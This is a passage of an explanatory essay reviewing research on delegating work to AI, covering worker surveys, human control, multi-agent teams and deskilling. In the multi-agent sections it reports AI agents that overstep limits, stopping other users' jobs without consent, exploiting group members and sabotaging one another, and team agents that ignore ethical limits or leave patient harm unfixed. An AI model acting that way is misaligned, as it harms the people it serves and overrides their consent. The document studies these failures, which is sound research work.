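Whoever assigns the work must decide what counts as a good assignment. In the invented auction, the agency won under the hospital's weights and the daughter won under the patient's. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured the weights people and language models use in a similar choice. They asked 200 people to act as managers and assign a series of projects to a human worker or an AI worker. For each project, the managers saw how accurate each worker would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work.

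The researchers fitted the answers to a formula in which the chance of choosing the human rises with

a × (human's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + b × human's enjoyment.

The ratio a/b, which was about 3.5, is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. A manager would therefore typically give a project to a human who was 10 points less accurate than the AI if the human's enjoyment score, on a scale up to 100, was about 35 points higher. Managers gave more weight to sparing somebody an unpleasant project than to giving somebody a pleasant one.

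A second experiment, with 600 new participants, labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high, so at high stakes it took about 61 points of enjoyment to offset 10 points of accuracy. People cared less about enjoyment when more depended on the result, but they did not ignore it.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. Most also gave enjoyment some weight, but the amount varied greatly, even among models from the same developer. When the stakes were low, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When the stakes were high, 19 gave it less weight than people did, and five never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. An organisation that let a language model assign its work would be adopting a trade-off between enjoyment and accuracy that it had probably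 never seen, and that could change when it switched models.

The label on the project strongly affects these models, so whoever writes it has a good deal of control over who gets the work. This suggests that if a hospital marked every discharge as high stakes, such a model would give nearly all of them to the agent with the best record. This is a new form of Davies's objection, since the higher level would be defining the task's importance as well as its aim.

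Enjoying a task is also different from having a claim to it. The daughter might not enjoy ringing care agencies and still have good reason to want to do it herself. The managers considered the worker's feelings, but the worker had no say, and the projects were imaginary.

### What workers and users ask for

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks from the workers' own jobs. Workers first had to think about job loss and whether they enjoyed the task, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do it if the system could do it completely.

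On average, workers rated their desire for automation above the middle of the five-point scale for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 per cent of the favourable answers, was to free time for more valuable work. In interviews, 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent felt it lacked a human quality.

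Shao and colleagues also used a five-level scale of human involvement, from tasks the AI agent handles entirely by itself to tasks it cannot do without a person's continuous involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 45.2 per cent of occupations. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the study's 52 AI experts thought necessary.

The last two results are hard to interpret because the survey asked how much collaboration workers thought a task would *need* to go well. An answer in the middle could express a wish to stay involved or a belief that the AI system would fail alone. The scale also describes equal partnership as "outperforming either alone", which pairs do not do on average. AI agents have also become much more capable since the survey, so workers who doubted their accuracy in early 2025 might answer differently today, though those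 who valued the human touch probably would not.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, separated these questions better and included life outside work. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI about 45 tasks. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel, money and health. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of answers and none of it in 16 per cent. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support.

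Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of wanting it to do more. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling tended to want it to do less. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after controlling for the other factors. When rating trust on a five-point scale, people gave an AI agent 3.0 and gave both a human worker and a human-AI team 3.4.

The written answers are closer to the hospital case. In 77 per cent of the answers about scheduling appointments, people who were open to some automation wanted AI to carry out the task itself. One of them wanted it to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In 92 per cent of the answers about emotional distress, they wanted help or collaboration. The daughter might similarly let her assistant ring the agencies but want to talk to her mother herself about who will wash her.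 Both jobs are part of arranging care, so a rule that assigned all of that work to one agent would not let her divide it this way.

### The 95 per cent who want to confirm

*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports a workplace survey in which 95 per cent of participants wanted a person always to confirm before an AI agent takes a critical business decision. In the same survey, 86 per cent wanted a person to be able to intervene, override the agent or disengage it. The three researchers, who work at the software company SAP, also conducted interviews, where examples of critical decisions included spending above a set limit and choosing a supplier.

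Their companion paper, *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, reports a sample of 22, so 95 per cent means all but one participant. The participants were mainly software developers, architects, product owners and data scientists at a workshop about AI agents, where they ticked items on a list. The result is a reasonable guide to what such people think an agent should do, but we can learn very little from it about workers in general.

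People mention control less often when nobody suggests it to them. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, only 8.8 per cent of written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a final say. That figure probably understates how many people want control, because respondents were asked only how AI should do the task, and only if they wanted it to do some of the work. Many may have taken a final say for granted. The share of people who want control probably lies between the two figures and depends on the decision.

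Paimann and colleagues also ran an experiment with 107 people who used AI at work. Participants chose between designs for a screen on which an AI agent plans how to load lorries. Detailed information about the agent's reasoning, next steps and data made them 38 percentage points more likely to choose a design. A warning on recommendations the agent had low confidence in added 22 points. A button to stop or pause the agent added only 5 points, which could be due to chance. Participants seem to have wanted to understand the agent more than to interrupt it, but the experiment may understate the button's value because they were only looking at screens and did not have to deal with an agent that was making a mistake.

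### Wanting control and using it well

Having a person confirm each decision is close to the arrangement in which pairs did worse than a stronger AI system alone, so a wish for control is not evidence that control will improve the result. People can also misjudge the benefit of handing work over, and their confidence in the result is not evidence of its quality. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, found that people who said beforehand they were comfortable delegating to AI finished much more confident in their work, but graders found it no more complete or valid than that of others. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a series of experiments, the third with 592 participants, reports that people overestimate what they gain by using AI on simple tasks.

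None of this shows that people are wrong to want to decide for themselves. On the self-government reading, a person may want to decide even if it means losing some accuracy, which in the hotel review study was four correct answers in a hundred. That loss could be acceptable for a patient who chooses her own carer, but it probably isn't for a manager who overrules a fall-risk system on behalf of forty patients, because the patients are the ones harmed by mistakes.

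The surveys tend to mix two kinds of control. One is judging whether an AI system is right about a particular case, which takes skill at the task, and people who lack that skill make the result worse. The other is saying what one wants, refusing a particular carer or withdrawing permission, which doesn't take that skill. A patient can know whom she is willing to let in without predicting missed visits better than the hospital's agent. One can infer from these experiments that a hospital could let an accurate AI system propose which cases go to the nurse while the patient keeps the choices about her own care. The system would need good estimates of its own errors, and somebody independent would have to check them.

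Even a choice that takes no special skill can fail to give people meaningful control. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that control is meaningful only if people understand what the system is doing and can effectively change it. A patient who needs a carer by Friday may be unable to do both.

### Short tasks with known answers

Experimenters mostly choose tasks with answers they can check, such as whether a photograph shows a poodle or whether a review is fake. Some parts of arranging care can be checked this way, such as whether the carer came, but a researcher cannot look up whether the patient is comfortable with the carer. For tasks without checkable answers, there may be no way to tell whether the person or the AI does better alone, and the main finding of both meta-analyses depends on knowing this.

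The tasks are also short. Fügener and colleagues' participants spent under an hour on their 100 photographs and did not learn which answers were right. The invented nurse's lack of practice increased the total number of errors only from the sixth week. Someone relying on an hour-long experiment would therefore choose the division of work that later leads to more errors. Vaccaro and colleagues say in their 2026 analysis that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

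Many participants are online workers with no attachment to the task, and in the same analysis such workers tended to benefit less from AI than others. The average gain could therefore be larger for professionals. People also find it easier to hand over a photograph for five cents than a job they regard as their own. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which reports field experiments on people working with human or AI partners, points out that delegation between people involves negotiation and trust as well as finding the best performer for each task. The AI agents in these experiments could edit text, choose images and exchange messages with their partners, which is closer to ordinary work than labelling photographs.

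An experiment that could settle the hospital case would have to follow families for months. Some hospitals would let their AI agent book care immediately, while others would send families the agent's figures and give them until a deadline to arrange it themselves. The researchers would count missed visits, ask patients whether they had the carers they wanted, and then switch the agent off for a week to see who could still arrange care.

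## Experiments with teams of AI agents

In the earlier example of abandonment, the hospital's agent, the insurer's system and the care office each left the patient to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People who would act if they were alone hold back when others could act too. Teams of AI agents show a similar pattern, which researchers can measure by giving the same job to one agent and to a team running on the same model.

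*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with individual agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published standards of behaviour less closely. Agents given a narrow part of the job overlooked limits that applied to the whole. In the consulting tasks, some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, and the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

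### Nine agents and a sepsis program

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

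Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, but a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose between keeping to the budget and saving more lives. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent writing a whole program with a team in which a manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the other two models.

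A second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more readers. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Another Claude model read every transcript to measure how the agents handled responsibility. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. It had to support each answer with a quotation. Mythos Preview's teams tested less often than its single agents, discovered less harm, and were less likely to fix the harm they discovered. Some agents said the repair was another agent's job, some argued the harm did not need fixing, and some said nothing.

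Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and repair, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap. On the news task they account for only 16 per cent, which could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84 per cent is a statistical association and doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

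The experiment measures how far a team departs from the choice that the same model would make alone. A higher safety score is not necessarily a better result, because a program that treated everybody would catch every case, but at a cost of $4,000 per patient.

### Why a safety lead helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close the gap. The table compares four of them with the single agent on the sepsis task, with results averaged over the five models.

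| Change from the basic team | Gain in safety score | Share of gain linked to testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |

The group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6. Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when the reviewing agents had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring agents to escalate concerns to the manager.

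The safety lead, one of the eight coding agents, was responsible for making the whole program safe and could edit any agent's files. A reviewer could only ask other agents to change their own modules, and the manager could read the files but not edit them. The lead had both the duty to check the whole program and the power to fix it, which probably explains why it did better than agents that had only one of these.

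The manager wrote the specification, a document about the safety of the whole system, before dividing up the work. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm. It seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious within its own module, so it complemented the lead.

Neither measure was reliable alone. The lead had uneven results with two of the models on the sepsis task, and on the news task it made little difference on average. Combining the two measures worked best, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. In ten consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics score of the team's proposals above the single agent's.

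Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, reach a similar conclusion by proof. Two agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and a larger group can avoid it only by electing one agent who then decides alone. The theorem concerns who can be blamed for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented, so it does not predict how AI agents will behave. Still, both works support giving one agent the final responsibility.

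For the hospital, this supports naming one person or institution that answers for the result and is able to act. A discharge manager who can see that a patient has no carer but cannot book one is in the same position as the manager agent. Responsibility need not move to a higher level, since the safety lead was an ordinary member of the team.

### One agent for each user

The sepsis agents all worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different people who share a resource. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message each other. The table shows three of the paper's four settings.

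| Shared resource | Measure of success | Model | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of released changes, compared with the best possible | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
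| | | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team did.

Agents in larger teams left more to others. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic setting, agents often failed to act on what they knew. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's team missed the deadline. With group orders, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having received it.

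These settings all have spillovers, which are the main reason in Oates's theorem for moving a decision to a higher level. A patient who takes the last appointment leaves none for the next patient, and an agent serving only the first has little reason to consider the second. The coordinator's advantage comes from scale and effects, as the added-value test requires. A presumption in favour of the closest agent should therefore be weak where users compete for something scarce.

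It doesn't follow that one agent should do everything. Paliskara and colleagues also tested smaller changes, and several of them worked as well as the coordinator or better:

- In the computing setting, each user kept an agent, and the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own and instructions to maximise total value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the coordinator.
- In the clinic, they told every agent to stop sending urgent patients elsewhere, to use information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 for a coordinator without those instructions.
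- For group orders, they reran cases that Opus 5's team had failed. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of them. Letting only a lead pay rescued 47 per cent, about the same as simply trying again.

The clinic's instructions resemble a European directive that sets common rules and leaves national authorities to carry them out. Similarly, if a dozen families want the same carer at eight in the morning, the hospital could decide the order in which patients get that visit and leave each family to arrange the rest. Competition for one carer is no reason for the hospital's agent to take over a daughter's search among agencies that have room.

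The total also doesn't show what happened to individual users. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where this happened usually scored higher. Davies's objection applies here too, because the researchers chose total value as the aim.

Agents that share information may still need to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which agents had nine jobs to place with two services, one able to take six and the other two. When all the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger service in all 24 repetitions, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. A rule that sent some agents to the smaller service would have been enough to fix this, without a central agent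 to place every job.

### When the centre serves itself

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies centres that may exploit the agents they serve, whereas the coordinator in *Worse Together* had no interests of its own. In the model, each agent can work alone or join a group and hand its decisions to the group's centre. A group has a fixed running cost κ per round, split equally among its m members. A member saves κ − κ/m by joining but loses ℓ by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile only if the saving is at least ℓ.

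In their simulations, κ is 1 and ℓ is 0.6. A member of a group of two saves 0.5, which is too little, and a member of a group of three saves 0.67. The smallest worthwhile group therefore has three members.

The largest safe group depends on how much the centre gains by exploiting a member. The centre can take 0.4 per round from a member, who is bound to the group for five rounds and then leaves. Since the game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, exploiting one member is worth about 1.96 to the centre. Once the member leaves, the centre has to pay a larger share of the running cost from then on. It loses about 2.26 this way if the group had seven members but only 1.70 if it had eight, because one departure raises its share by less in a larger group. The threat of leaving therefore protects members only in groups of up to seven. A population of 30 agents needs at least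 five rival centres for all of them to delegate safely.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 agents each, all using GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Five simulations began with all agents under one centre and five with every agent independent. Each ran for 20 periods of five rounds. Rival centres formed in every simulation, and 117 of the 200 periods had at least two groups of three to seven members. But the groups grew to as many as 14 members, the centres exploited their members, and the members left and formed new groups.

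| Starting arrangement | Exploitation of members after the first period | Centres' share of the gains from delegation |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 52.9% of member-rounds | 104.4% |
| Independent agents | 42.2% of member-rounds | 91.9% |

A share above 100 per cent means that the members, taken together, would have been better off alone. Rivalry protected them poorly, even though every exploited member had to leave. One likely reason is that the formula assumes nobody replaces a departing member, whereas centres in the simulations could attract new members and sometimes win back old ones.

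The researchers also presented GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, with the same 1,988 situations in which Luna had made decisions. Sol began new exploitation in 42 per cent of them and Luna in 32 per cent. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations emphasised that others would replace the members who left, while Luna's emphasised the lasting harm of losing them. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices.

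The game rewards self-interest, so these rates do not predict how often an agent instructed to serve patients would exploit those patients. The mechanism is still relevant to an organisation that profits from its position, such as an insurer whose system steers patients to cheaper care. This suggests that a right to leave gives little protection if losing one family barely affects the organisation and another patient arrives the next day. Having several rival centres would help only if they were worse off when they lost users.

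### Tasks that gain from a centre

Most comparisons of designs leave out self-interest and measure only performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared one agent with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models. In a central team, an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task, and in an independent team they do not communicate. The table shows each team's change in success rate relative to the single agent on five of the six sets.

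| Task | Single agent's success rate | Central team | Decentralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

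Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a centrally coordinated team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

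Central coordination also used nearly four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent needed for the same performance. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The office tasks were a small exception, and the models tested are now old. If the pattern still holds, fewer tasks will benefit from a team as single agents improve.

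Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, so the larger figures overstate what a user would notice.

Teams also look better than they are when compared with a single agent that gets only one attempt. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies and found that teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single agent that could try several times or had a similar budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that one agent matches or beats a team with the same reasoning budget, unless the single agent has trouble using all the material it is given.

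Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents who all have the same information cannot add to it by talking. They can if each knows something different, as the daughter and the hospital's agent do, but AI agents often fail to use what the others know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the facts that favoured the better option spread among the agents. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This is a good reason to collect the facts in one place, though whoever collects them need not also make the decision.

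Who divides the work may matter more than how many agents share it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a task on which an expert's division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while teams designed automatically by software failed.

The evidence for mixed designs is weaker than it looks. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen settings from fully central to fully decentralised and found that some intermediate setting beat both extremes in five of six cases. But thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate, so even if all fifteen were equally good, an intermediate one would come first by luck in about five cases out of six. The paper's other finding, that no single setting was best for every task, is more useful.

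### From simulations to deployed agents

One large project outside the laboratory is consistent with the case for central coordination. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, first gave its agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, but agents kept tasks locked for too long or failed to release them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company ended up with planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided whether the project was finished. Hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code this way.

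That is one company's experience, without a controlled comparison. A title alone may also achieve little. When Anthropic had teams build a computer game, naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had a much more specific job than the chief executive.

The kinds of failure probably carry over to ordinary use better than the sizes of the gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet at once, and Paliskara and colleagues built every scenario around a shortage, so neither study shows how often such conflicts ordinarily arise. In most of these experiments, every agent in a team ran on the same model. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different makers and histories. That should reduce their tendency to choose the same option, but different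 makers could also give them incompatible instructions. In Anthropic's tests, agents with conflicting goals sabotaged one another's work, although 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Real incidents have already involved groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points out that developers' safety reports contain very few tests of agents in groups. A hospital that relied on such a report would know little about how its agents behave together.

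None of these teams included a person. The clinic's patients were invented, so they couldn't call the clinic back themselves, complain to a manager or ask a daughter to take over. A hospital could learn more by running its past discharges through both a single agent and its team of agents, then counting how many patients each failed to arrange care for.

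## What happens to human skill and institutions when AI takes over

Such a count would measure how well AI agents arrange care, but not what happens to the people and institutions that used to arrange it. A nurse may lose a skill, a town may lose its care office, and a patient may lose the company of the person who used to phone her. Researchers know most about the loss of skill, because they can test what people can still do without the AI system they had been using.

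### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether doctors who get used to these marks find fewer adenomas without them (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the system was introduced with three months after.

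| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is unlikely to be chance. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Even with the system on, their rate was 25.3 per cent, no better than the 28.4 per cent before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

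The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes that winter could explain the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be unusually good results returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

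In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the finding more favourably, as skill reallocation. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI system fails. They recommend regular work with the AI system off, which is similar to the DeepMind proposal to give people practice. In a reply to such letters, three of the Polish study's researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

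Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

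| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. But the trial had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors had gained an average of 17 months' experience by the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in that phase.

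The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI system is gone. If so, it would be closer to a lapse of attention than a lost skill. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms for three years, and detection without AI did not decline there either. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those of the 53 doctors with high detection rates kept improving without AI, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. Here too, three years of ordinary learning could have concealed some harm.

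*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence only in the Polish study, so it gives a gloomier picture than the three studies do together. The case that experienced doctors lose this skill within months is weak. Nobody has yet tested doctors who have worked for years with the AI system always on, and a hospital would need those results most.

### Learning with an assistant

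Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had the skill, students and new staff still have to acquire it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with mathematics in a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. All three later took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares the two chatbot groups' results with those of the first group.

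| Version | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

Students tended to rely too heavily on the ordinary chatbot. The safeguards largely removed the harm, but students who used the tutor with safeguards still learned no more than those who worked alone, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would greatly overrate it. The trial covered one school and a few topics, and the model is now old.

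Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers for Anthropic. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had not used before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, against 67 for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Reports of a "17 per cent" drop understate the difference, because 17 points is about a quarter of the higher score. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks on average.

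Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix one error after another | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
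| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group had AI write the code and still learned the most, so delegation did not always prevent learning. But the groups averaged only about four people, and participants chose their own approach. People who ask how code works might have learned more anyway.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern with many more people. In three experiments with 1,222 participants, they gave some people an AI assistant and then removed it without warning. The first experiment, on fractions, excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment avoided this flaw by testing everyone beforehand. In it, people who had been given AI solved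 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. The 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI.

Sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and pay did not depend on the answers, so some of the results may reflect annoyance at losing the assistant rather than reduced ability. The Turkish trial is better evidence of lost ability because its students had a reason to care about mathematics.

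Whether the loss matters depends on why the person was doing the task. A student solves practice problems to learn, so a chatbot that solves them defeats the purpose. A programmer who will use a library once may lose nothing useful, but one who will check an AI agent's code for years needs to understand it. The daughter ringing care agencies is more like the first programmer if she does it only once, and more like the second if she will manage her mother's care for the rest of her mother's life.

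### Places where people helped one another

On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public and without pay, and anyone can later search the answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To help separate the effect of ChatGPT from other trends, they compared the site with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. New posts received similar votes to older ones, so the decline was not limited to the worst questions.

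Most of the people who stopped asking were probably better served by ChatGPT, which answered in seconds instead of making them wait for a stranger. Everyone else lost out, because other people can't use a private answer when they have the same problem next year, or correct its mistakes. This is a spillover of the kind in Oates's theorem, and it built up through reasonable individual choices, as with the forty families and the town's care office.

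The size of that loss is uncertain. In 2023, AI models seemed likely to run short of new answers to learn from. Today's agents can read a program's source code and test their own solutions, so they depend less on human answers than those early models did. But they do not replace the group of people who knew one another's work and could tell a beginner that they were asking the wrong question.

A smaller case is decomp.dev, a website for decompilation projects, which rebuild readable source code from finished games so that fans can, for example, run the games in widescreen. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* says the site began in 2024 to track these projects and help their community grow, with progress bars to motivate volunteers. In October 2026 the site's creator announced the end of the public index and said AI had broken the community side of the work.

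Accounts differ on why the index closed. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, emphasises that AI now easily does work that used to be very difficult. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes a complaint about "bad actors" who abuse the volunteers' open-source projects. The difference matters because rules or licences might limit abuse, but a hobby that AI has made too easy would lose some of its point even if everybody behaved well. Koebler's headline also overstates what happened. One index closed, and Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site will keep its records of existing projects.

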